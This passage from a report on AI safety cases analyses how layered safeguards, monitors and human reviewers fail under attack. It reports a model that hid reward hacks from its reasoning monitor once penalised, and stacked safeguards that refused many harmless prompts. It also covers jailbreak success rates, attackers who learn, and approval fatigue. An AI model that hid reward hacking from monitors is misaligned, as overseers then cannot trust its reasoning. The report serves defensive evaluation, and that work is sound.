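Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a composed estimate for each stack by counting the behaviours on which every safeguard in it had failed when attacked alone. This is better than multiplying the separate rates, which would give a breach rate of 14% for the six safeguards other than the guard model. That figure is largely the result of counting the attempts that fail against the bare model six times, once in each separate rate.

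The better method was still too optimistic.

| Stack (on Vicuna) | Composed estimate | Measured | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

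None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-safeguard stack outperformed its strongest member by about seven percentage points, but the composed estimate was 17 points. On Llama 2, the attacker breached the same six safeguards on 6.3% of attempts, compared with a composed estimate of 1.3% and a rate of 5.3% for the best safeguard alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions among the safeguards. For the pairs, their control suggests a simpler explanation based on chance variation between runs of the attack. The attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours against the bare model, but not on the same 74% each time. The correlation between runs was 0.62, so the formula for joint failures implies that two runs would both succeed on only 67% of behaviours. The composed estimate counts a behaviour only if every separate attack on it succeeded, so it would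 be about seven points too low even for two safeguards that did nothing. The observed gaps for the four pairs were between 6.7 and 8.7 points. With six safeguards, six separate attacks must all succeed, so the shortfall should be larger.

The composed estimate is too low whether the cause is luck or interaction between the safeguards, but a developer should want to know which it is. Attacking each safeguard several times, and counting a behaviour as breached if any attempt succeeds, reduces the error only if it comes from luck.

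#### Refusing harmless requests

The evidence for interaction is much stronger on harmless requests, where no attacker was involved and all three repeats gave the same results. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts that the benchmark's makers had written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8 of them. With one safeguard added, the number refused ranged from 8 to 39, depending on the safeguard, and at least one safeguard refused 60 of the prompts. The full stack of seven refused 83, including all of those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

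The two safeguards that change how the model answers probably explain this. The refusal-priming prompt makes the model more cautious, and the aggregator gives it garbled text. The model might still answer a borderline question when only one of these is in place, but refuse when both are.

On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. These rates would be lower in everyday use, because the prompts in both sets were chosen to look somewhat risky. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions, and it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. But a developer who relied on the composed estimate would have expected the stack to refuse 60 of the 100 prompts in the first set, when it actually refused 83.

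Overlap between safeguards reduces the number of harmless prompts refused, although it weakens security. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently, 81 of the 100 would have been refused by at least one safeguard, instead of 60. A safeguard chosen because it works differently from the others will tend to catch harmful requests they miss, but also to refuse harmless requests they would have answered.

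#### A second attacker

The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the first attacker, with a breach rate of 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attacker that worked differently and had about a thirtieth of the search budget. The breach rates for the other six safeguards fell by 46 to 68 percentage points, as one would expect from the smaller budget, but the guard model's rose to 19%.

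The ranking of the safeguards also changed. The refusal-priming prompt was useless against the first attacker, with a breach rate of 75%, but had the lowest rate of all against the second, at 7%. The second attacker breached the bare model only 22% of the time, so the guard model's 19% was hardly an improvement. This comparison is slightly biased against the safeguards, because each faced more searching than the bare model did. A claim that the guard model protects better than the priming prompt would have held only for the first attacker.

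Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the combination of stack, attacker and model. A safety case that gives a miss rate should therefore specify all three.

### What the experiment can't settle

Developers would most want results for the full stack of seven safeguards, but these results are the least informative. On Vicuna, the attacker breached the stack in 7 of 300 attempts. The composed estimate was equivalent to 5 breaches, and the guard model alone had allowed 9. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. A tester would need roughly 7,000 attempts in each group to reliably distinguish a breach rate of 2.3% from one of 1.7%. On Llama 2, the attacker never breached the stack in 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no successful attack found within their budget, not as a breach rate of zero.

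Other studies would face the same difficulty, because the method works when safeguards are weak and stops working when they are strong, and a safety case is usually about strong ones. Removing the guard model restored the resolution, but it also changed the system. A ten-point gap for six mediocre safeguards can't be used to estimate the gap for a stack that stops 98% of attacks.

The grading was noisy. When the AI grader judged the same response twice, it changed its verdict on whether there had been a breach about one time in 21. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, most of which turned out to be harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the unjudged responses as safe, they would have understated the main attack's success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards. One of the two researchers also labelled 618 responses by hand, mostly difficult ones, and found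 494 breaches, compared with 402 in the automated labels. Errors like these can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could affect comparisons between the weaker safeguards, where the differences are only a few points.

Repeating the test also changed the conclusion. On Llama 2, the first two runs against the bare model had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which would have confirmed the main result. After a third run, the average correlation fell to 0.30, with separate estimates ranging from 0.17 to 0.50, and the comparison no longer confirmed the main result.

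Both models were small and about three years old, every attack consisted of a single message, and the stack ran in only one order. The percentages therefore have no direct bearing on the systems that companies release now. What may carry over is the direction of the error. In every comparison with enough breaches to be informative, and on both models, the composed estimate of security was too favourable, as was the composed estimate of false refusals on Vicuna. (Llama 2 refused so many harmless prompts by itself that there was nothing left to compare.)

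### A penalty that weakened a monitor

The safeguards in that experiment all act while the model is in use. Measures a developer takes during training can also weaken a safeguard that acts later. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

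In October 2026, Google described what happened when a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task, such as by editing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

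Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But a monitor that reads the reasoning and catches every hack the model mentions would have missed 11.2% of hacks at the start of training and 36.4% at the end, with no change to the monitor. If hacks also became 26% more common, as the model's solutions suggest, roughly four times as many would have got past the monitor at the end as at the start.

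In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. This is decent evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, but weaker evidence that it caused more hacking, since models can learn to hack with or without such a penalty. Google analysed one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

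A tendency claim should name the outcome that matters and the other safeguards that must keep working for the claim to hold. In this run, penalising talk of shortcuts did reduce such talk, and a trial would have confirmed it. But a safety case needs to show that the penalty reduces harm from the system as a whole, and the evidence suggests the opposite. A test of the penalty should therefore measure shortcuts in the solutions themselves, where the model's choice of words makes no difference.

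Training on written reasoning can also make that reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their final output. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, including training against a monitor in one case. Both results concern training on written reasoning, but the effects were opposite because the rewards were different. Knowing only that a model was trained on its written reasoning is therefore not enough to reliably predict whether monitoring will become easier or harder, though knowing the specific reward might be.

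### A test plan

A developer with limited time can learn a good deal from testing four kinds of configuration: the whole stack, no safeguards, the stack with one safeguard removed, and the stack with a chosen pair removed. The developer should run both harmful and harmless requests through every configuration and keep everything else constant. Tests with safeguards missing should run in an isolated copy of the system.

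Before these tests, the developer should confirm that every safeguard is running. One way is to send each safeguard a few requests it is known to catch, then check the logs for that safeguard's own verdict. The logs should also record the version of every model, because part of Yang's test ran on the wrong version.

For the assistant, the results for the 1,000 harmful requests might look like this. (Switching off refusal training means using a version of the model that never had it.)

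| Configuration | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| All three safeguards on | 20 |
| Input classifier off | 25 |
| Refusal training off | 22 |
| Output classifier off | 34 |
| Refusal training and output classifier both off | 100 |
| All three off | 1,000 |

A leave-one-out test removes one safeguard at a time to measure how much each adds to this particular stack. It understates the value of a backup while the safeguard it backs up is working. Removing refusal training, for example, lets through only two more harmful answers. But if the output classifier went down for an afternoon, there would be 34 harmful answers with refusal training and 100 without it. A developer would therefore be making a mistake to drop refusal training because of its leave-one-out result.

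Removing a pair reveals this. Call the two safeguards A and B, and leave all the others on. Let m₁₁ be the miss rate with both on, m₁₀ with only A on, m₀₁ with only B on, and m₀₀ with both off. The interaction contrast is the effect of A when B is present, minus the effect of A when B is absent:

(m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀)

With refusal training as A and the output classifier as B, this comes to (2.0% − 2.2%) − (3.4% − 10%), or 6.4 percentage points. Refusal training reduces the miss rate by 6.6 points without the output classifier but by only 0.2 points with it.

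A contrast of zero would mean that refusal training prevents the same number of harmful answers in both cases. But a positive contrast doesn't prove that two safeguards share a weakness, because even independent safeguards leave less for each other to catch. To test for independence, the developer should use a ratio:

(m₁₁ × m₀₀) ÷ (m₁₀ × m₀₁)

The ratio is 1 if A stops the same share of harmful requests whether or not B is on. Here it is about 2.7, so joint misses are 2.7 times as common as they would be if the two safeguards worked independently. A ratio below 1 would mean that the safeguards reinforce each other. The developer should choose between the two measures before running the test. The difference in points is more useful for deciding how much harm a safeguard prevents, and the ratio is more useful for deciding whether to multiply the safeguards' separate miss rates.

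For Alotaibi and Ahmed's four pairs, the ratio is between 1.00 and 1.02. The pairs therefore show no sign of interaction on security when the calculation includes the bare model, which is consistent with luck as the explanation. But each figure is based on 300 attempts, so a true ratio 10% above or below 1 would be easy to miss.

Each pair of safeguards requires only one more configuration, with both removed, because the tests of the whole stack and the leave-one-out versions already supply the other three miss rates. Adding a conversation reader and identity checks would give the assistant seven safeguards. A developer could then test 13 of the 128 possible configurations: the whole stack, the bare model, seven leave-one-out versions and four pairs.

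The best pairs to test are those where one safeguard changes what the other receives, or where both depend on the same component, such as the small language model behind both classifiers. A map of dependencies will suggest other pairs, and testers can rank the pairs by checking each one for conflicts before running any tests. Leave-one-out tests also catch some problems that involve three safeguards. In the stack where three slow checks together exceeded the two-second limit, switching off any one of them would let the other two finish, and the miss rate might fall. If removing any safeguard makes the system safer, that is an urgent reason to look for an interaction.

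Replaying the same requests through each configuration makes the comparisons precise, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve against the assembled stack. To measure that, the developer needs to run new attacks on the whole stack, using at least two methods and running each at least three times. The safety case should report these results separately from the replayed ones, with the attacker's methods and budget beside each figure. If the results differ between methods as sharply as they did for the guard model, the developer should base any bound on the worse result, not the average.

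## Modelling what users and attackers do

The harm an assistant does in public use depends on how often attacks get past its safeguards, how many people attempt them, how long they keep trying, and how well they could have managed without the assistant. Red-teaming can't supply the last three figures, so a developer who wants to claim a level of risk has to model people as well as safeguards.

### From lost time to expected harm

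*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to model users and attackers. Its imaginary developer wants to show that the expected harm added by misuse of its AI assistant is below a set bound. The developer is worried about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

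Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how much of an attacker's time they take up. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. Red-teamers try to get them answered, in any order and with any wording, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). The results give a curve for each red-teamer relating the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent evading safeguards. If someone gets nine refusals and then an answer, this method counts the time spent on all ten attempts, whereas a miss rate per request would count the nine refusals as successes for the safeguards.

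The developer then feeds the curves into an uplift model. Uplift is the increase in risk caused by making an AI system available, compared with not doing so. The model has four main inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year;
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time people will invest in an attempt;
- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, with separate curves for no assistant, an unprotected assistant and a safeguarded one;
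- *E*(*r*), the time a person loses to safeguards while getting *r* requests answered.

With *D* for the expected damage per success, the equations are

R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(safeguarded) = aD ∫ p_safeguarded(t) f(t) dt

Uplift = R(safeguarded) − R(none)

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, allowing for the fact that some people give up sooner than others. (The published version of the first equation has the unprotected assistant's curve in it. This is apparently a misprint, since the definitions call for the no-assistant curve.)

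A fourth equation brings in the safeguards:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here *Q* is the number of requests a person makes per month with an unprotected assistant. Suppose *Q* is 100, and 100 answered requests give a 2% chance of success. If getting those 100 answers past the safeguards takes an extra month of effort, the person reaches the same 2% after two months instead of one, so the safeguards stretch the curve over time without lowering the probability it reaches.

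### A worked example

Suppose experts expect 10 attempts a year at some serious harm, and people invest an average of 2.7 months in each attempt. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the chance of success is proportional to the time invested, so only the average time matters.

| Version | Chance of success per month | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 0.135 | |
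| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 0.54 | 0.405 |
| Safeguarded, evasion doubles the time | 1% | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| Safeguarded, evasion adds 10% to the time | 1.8% | 0.491 | 0.356 |

The first figure for expected successes is 10 × 2.7 × 0.5%, and the others are calculated the same way. Uplift in the table is measured in extra successes per year, so the developer would multiply it by *D* to get harm.

The estimate of 10 attempts is itself uncertain. If the experts can say only that there will be between 3 and 30, uplift could be as low as 0.04 (3 attempts, evasion doubles the time) or as high as 1.07 (30 attempts, evasion adds 10%). The number of attempts accounts for a factor of 10 in this 26-fold range and the safeguards account for a factor of 2.6, so even a perfect red-team exercise would still leave a tenfold range.

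The safeguarded assistant is still safer than the unprotected one throughout this range. The number of attempts is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the safeguards prevent half of the successes in one case and only 9% in the other. A developer whose limit is 0.5 extra successes a year could therefore defend the claim that the safeguarded assistant is safer. It could not defend releasing the assistant, because although the middle estimate of 0.135 is well under the limit, the upper end is twice the limit.

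Ratios also avoid the problem. In their expert-elicited risk models, Murray and colleagues define one kind of uplift as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. In the example, that ratio is 2 when evasion doubles the time, regardless of the number of attempts. But a regulator still needs the number of attempts to estimate how much harm to expect.

Averaging the red team's results can also hide risk. Suppose evasion adds 10% to the time half of all attackers need and 190% to the time the other half need. Evasion still doubles the time on average, but the uplift is 0.204 instead of 0.135, because the quick attackers gain more than the slow ones lose. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by keeping the full distribution of the red team's results.

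They call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and the example mostly supports this. Without the model, a developer might spend another year refining its red-team tests even though the number of attempts is the bigger unknown. The danger is that somebody will copy 0.135 into a safety case without the range.

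### Six assumptions, and what adaptation does to them

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false. A person who adapts to the safeguards can violate at least five of the six.

| Assumption | Does adaptation break it? | Likely error in the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody succeeds in under two weeks. | Not usually, unless somebody finds a shortcut | Too low |
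| 2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly. | Yes: safeguards put some people off, and news of a jailbreak attracts others | Either way |
| 3. Attempts are independent. | Yes: people share methods | Too low |
| 4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. | Yes: refusals may discourage people, and help may keep them going | Either way |
| 5. People make the same requests as they would without safeguards, in the same order. | Yes: they rephrase, skip steps or use another tool | Usually too low |
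| 6. People want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more. | Yes: someone with a working jailbreak may stock up before it stops working | Too low |

The second assumption matters a great deal because much of the spread comes from the number of attempts. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open AI releases, safeguards instead deter a share of opportunistic misuse, even if sophisticated users can remove them. Suppose safeguards deter 3 of the 10 people in the example from using the assistant. Uplift falls from 0.135 to 0.054 if those 3 give up altogether, but only to 0.095 if they make their attempts without the assistant. A developer therefore needs to know what people do after being deterred, and its own logs won't contain that information.

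Sharing (assumption 3) raises the expected number of successes, because one shared jailbreak can cut everybody's evasion time at once, and it also makes successes cluster. An expected 0.27 successes a year could mean roughly a 24% chance of at least one success, if attempts are independent, or a 1-in-37 chance of ten successes in the same year and otherwise none. A decision-maker might reasonably regard those as different risks.

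The sixth assumption affects the test. A red-teamer with a jailbreak that works on every request could get the whole set answered in one sitting, before the developer had patched anything. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch every 24 hours, as in public use, and also after every three answers. They justify the extra patches by supposing that experts judge three answers a day to be the most a novice can use. If a real attacker collects 40 answers in an evening and works through them later, the test overstates how much patching helps.

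Clymer and colleagues say that all six assumptions can be made conservative, meaning that the developer can choose values that tend to overstate the risk. This is difficult because uplift is the difference between attackers' success with the assistant and their success without it. If experts cautiously put the chance of success without an assistant at 0.8% a month instead of 0.5%, they raise the estimate of existing danger but lower the assistant's uplift from 0.135 to 0.054. A conservative estimate of uplift has to combine a high chance of success with the assistant and a low chance without it.

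### Testing account bans separately

Testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the same work by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). For example, if the developer kept banning its red-teamers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results would vary more.

Clymer and colleagues use two evaluations. In the main evaluation, red-teamers keep their accounts even when they would have been banned, but the developer tells them about each ban and adds a penalty to their time. In the ban evaluation, a different red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and the results determine the size of the penalty. Experts adjust this penalty for illegal methods that the red team can't use.

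If red-teamers in the main evaluation would have been banned five times while getting 100 requests answered, and the second team needs three days to open a new account, the developer adds 15 days to *E*(100).

This method captures one interaction, since a stricter classifier flags more messages and so gives red-teamers more notional bans and a larger penalty. But it assumes every ban delays an attacker equally. A real attacker might take three days to work out how to open accounts in bulk, then need only an hour for each new one. Or they might run out of usable identity documents after the second ban and be unable to open another account. Each red team also does only one of the two tasks, finding jailbreaks or replacing banned accounts, so neither test shows how a ban changes the search for jailbreaks. An attacker on their last account may send far fewer risky messages, which slows the search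 but also gives the classifiers less to flag.

The imaginary assistant's review backlog delays each ban by about six days, so applying the penalty immediately in the model would overstate what bans achieve. The developer could check the combined estimate by having a few red-teamers face real bans from start to finish and comparing their total time with it.

### When attempts number in the thousands

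An assumption of ten attempts a year suits harms that are rare and hard to carry out. Common computer crime could involve thousands or millions of attempts, especially if AI agents make them. Even a low miss rate then does little to prevent at least one breach. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past the assistant's safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% after 35 attempts and reaches 87% after 100.

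Reported success rates therefore mean little without the number of tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) collected developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which attackers craft inputs to get around a model's safeguards. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a single try would succeed less than 7% of the time.

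Can more layers make up for more attempts? Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, studied the question for computer networks. If each of *n* defences fails with probability *p*, and *N* attacks are all different from one another, the chance of at least one breach is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When breaches are rare, *N* is roughly *L*/*pⁿ*, so the number of attacks a defender can withstand grows exponentially with the number of defences. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of any breach from five attacks at about 0.1%. Adding fifteen more defences of the same quality would keep that chance at about 0.1% against a million attacks.

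This calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. In the earlier example, where a tenth of requests were hard for every safeguard, ten safeguards together missed 1.4% of requests, rather than the one in ten billion expected under independence. Over a million varied attempts, ten independent safeguards would have a one-in-10,000 chance of letting any through, while the ten in the example would let through about 14,000. Protection still grows exponentially with each new safeguard, but too slowly to help much. An eleventh safeguard would offset a 22% increase in attempts, compared with a tenfold increase if the safeguards were independent.

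The attacks have to be independent too. Lohn points out that when today's automated attackers all use the same technique, a target usually stops either all of them or none, so a million copies of one attack are little worse than a single attack. AI could change this by making each attempt different.

#### Attackers who learn

Lohn also considers attackers who break one defence at a time and keep it broken. The expected number of failed attempts before they have broken all the defences is then

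N = n(1 − p)/p

Two safeguards that each fail 2% of the time would hold out for an average of 98 attempts against an attacker who learns to beat them one at a time, and about 2,500 against one who learns nothing and has to beat both at once. A third such safeguard would add only 49 attempts for the attacker who learns, but would make the other attacker's task 50 times longer. An AI developer can make learning harder by giving the same response whichever safeguard blocked the request, so that attackers can't tell which one to work on.

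When attackers learn from their attempts, defences mainly give the defender more time to catch them. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The chance that anyone gets through undetected is just under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of defences, their strength or the detection rate cuts that chance to around one in 100 million.

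A slightly lower detection rate also changes the result sharply. In Lohn's example, the chance of a breach rises from under 5% to about 59% if the detection rate is 4% instead of 5%. Few developers could measure their detection rate to within one percentage point in public use, so a specific breach probability calculated from this model would be very unreliable. It is much safer to claim that better detection reduces breaches, and that the effect is large when attackers need many attempts.

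Lohn leaves out information-sharing between attackers, reasoning that they would fear tipping off defenders. That may be reasonable for break-ins to a particular company, but it is doubtful for AI assistants, since people post jailbreaks publicly. Lohn also leaves out the benefit of repairs, though fixing a defence after one attack also stops everyone else who had broken it. The two omissions push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

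Attackers who adapt to a whole pipeline have beaten defences that looked strong in fixed tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reports finding jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests in every system it has tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A safety case therefore can't claim that determined experts will fail to get through, but it can compare how much time they need for different models.

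### What ordinary users do after a refusal

Most people who meet a safeguard aren't attackers, and most conversations contain no refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined samples from two public collections of chats and found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one and under 1% in the other. Users who gave feedback were mostly reacting to poor answers. But on a very large service, even a small share of refusals can involve many people, and their reactions affect how well the safeguards work.

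The best measurements of retrying come from people who use chatbots to write stories. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from a service that gave free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations. It compared the same users' behaviour after refusals and after ordinary responses. Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an ordinary response. For the average user, about 36% of the resends after a refusal got past it.

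Of 1,000 prompts that followed a refusal, about 170 would be resends, and roughly 60 of those would get an answer. A test that sends each request once would record all 60 as stopped. Tries also aren't fully independent. Among people who retried both in the same conversation and in a new one, resends escaped refusal 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% in a new one. Of the related prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues linked, 94% were in separate conversations, so a developer who looks for retries one conversation at a time would miss most of them.

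The logs contain little evidence that refusals push people towards jailbreaks. In 83% of the groups of related prompts that contained a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt, before the model had refused anything. Users might still have learned from earlier stories to expect refusals. Much of the sensitive material was erotic fiction, the models date from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, and people who accept public logging may be unusual, so the percentages shouldn't go into a safety case about hacking. But the evidence that refusals increase retrying is fairly good.

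People who are refused by one AI system can also switch to another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 170 active users and found that 82% had used at least two AI chat services in the past six months, and 53% had used three or more. Content filtering was among their most common frustrations. However, the respondents came largely from technology forums, and using several services doesn't show that people switch because of refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) comes closer to measuring that. It modelled the choices of people who compared pairs of models on a public website, and found that stricter refusals by commercial models let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. Attackers can also switch to an easier target, since *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of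 getting past safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between frontier models.

Attackers can switch between assistants, which complicates the baseline of the uplift model. Suppose a rival assistant already gives attackers a 1% chance of success per month, and the developer's safeguarded assistant also gives them 1%. Adding the developer's assistant leaves the chance unchanged, so its uplift is zero. The rival's developer can make the same argument, and each is correct given its own baseline. But with neither assistant available, the chance would be 0.5%, so together they are responsible for 0.135 extra successes a year. A reviewer should ask which other tools the developer counted in its baseline, and what the uplift would be if every developer reasoned the same way.

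### When people are part of the stack

Users and staff also act as safeguards. Developers expect users to notice wrong answers and confirm an AI agent's risky actions, and expect reviewers to recognise abuse. A safety case that relies on people for any of these tasks needs evidence about how well they do it.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. People who ask an assistant about medicine or law seldom learn the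 right answer soon afterwards, so a developer can't assume that experience will teach them when to doubt it.

AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked obscure questions about films, with or without AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. In another, AI advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Paying for accuracy helped only a little. With a small reward for each right answer and an equal penalty for each wrong one, people with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time.

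These experiments show how people behave when the advice is bad, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that would produce bad advice. The experiments don't show how often people would go wrong with an assistant that is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A developer can use this research to argue that users will catch fewer errors than they would if they worked alone, but it needs its own trial to estimate how many fewer.

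Feeling protected may also make people less careful. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites research on this effect, known as risk compensation, including a study that linked helmet rules in youth ice hockey to rougher play. This research is a reason to test whether users check an assistant's work less once they hear about its safeguards, but it can't be used to estimate how large that effect would be.

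#### Tired reviewers

Reviewers change with experience too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

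The AI agents may have started writing better code, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and say they can't establish the cause. They lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. That pattern suggests habituation, but reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults for them to find.

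When requests for approval are frequent, people can stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents causing trouble with users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically, in 31 the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do, and some involved both. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't file a report when it does. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

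More oversight can therefore produce a worse result. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The second reviewer is more likely to approve a dangerous action. The paper's evidence comes from modelling, not tests on people, but a simple calculation shows how the effect could arise. Suppose the imaginary assistant's classifiers flag 80% of abusive conversations and fresh reviewers recognise 90% of those, so staff catch 72% of the total. If the developer lowers the thresholds so that the classifiers flag 95%, but the extra work tires the reviewers so much that they recognise only 60% of those, staff catch 57%.

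Attackers could cause this deliberately. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A test with rested reviewers and a short queue would miss both. The developer can get a more realistic figure by planting known abusive conversations in the normal review queue, on quiet and busy days, and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

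## Carrying test results into deployment

The developer can find out how well its reviewers perform this month by planting known abusive conversations in the review queue. The safety case also has to cover later months, when people will send requests that nobody has tested. Part of the difficulty is statistical and would remain even if the test matched public use exactly.

### What a clean test establishes

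Suppose the developer draws *n* harmful requests at random from the same mix that the public will send, and the stack stops every one. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. A clean run of 300 requests therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% at that confidence level, and ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 requests. One miss among those 300,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the developer would need about 174,000 more clean requests to lower it to 1 in 100,000 again.

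Sending that many requests is feasible. If each takes five seconds and the developer runs 100 at a time, the whole test takes about four hours. Checking the answers is harder. An AI grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would give staff 300 false alarms to read, and a grader that misses harmful answers could make the system look safer than it is.

The limit also applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. The assistant's engineers retrain the input classifier every month, and strictly speaking, earlier test results don't count toward the limit for the new version. The developer could argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one, but that claim needs its own evidence.

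### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this arithmetic to flight software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would average about ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000.

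Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could reach the target faster by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from a real program whose failure rate had fallen to about 1 in 1,300 inputs after engineers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after engineers had removed 23 faults, but the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

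Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem, because it is much easier to refute independence by testing than to establish it. Suppose two safeguards would both miss one case in a million if they were independent, but they actually both miss one in 100,000. A developer who runs 10,000 tests still has a 90% chance of seeing no joint miss, and might wrongly conclude that the safeguards are independent.

AI developers can run tests in parallel and much faster than real use, which gives them an advantage over aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli accept that very low failure rates can be measured for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. At the pace above, though, showing a miss rate below one in a billion would take three billion requests and nearly five years, and the requests would still have to resemble what attackers send.

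Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the point in terms of what an observer should expect next. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system, the chance that it survives a further time *t*, after running for a time *t₀* without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

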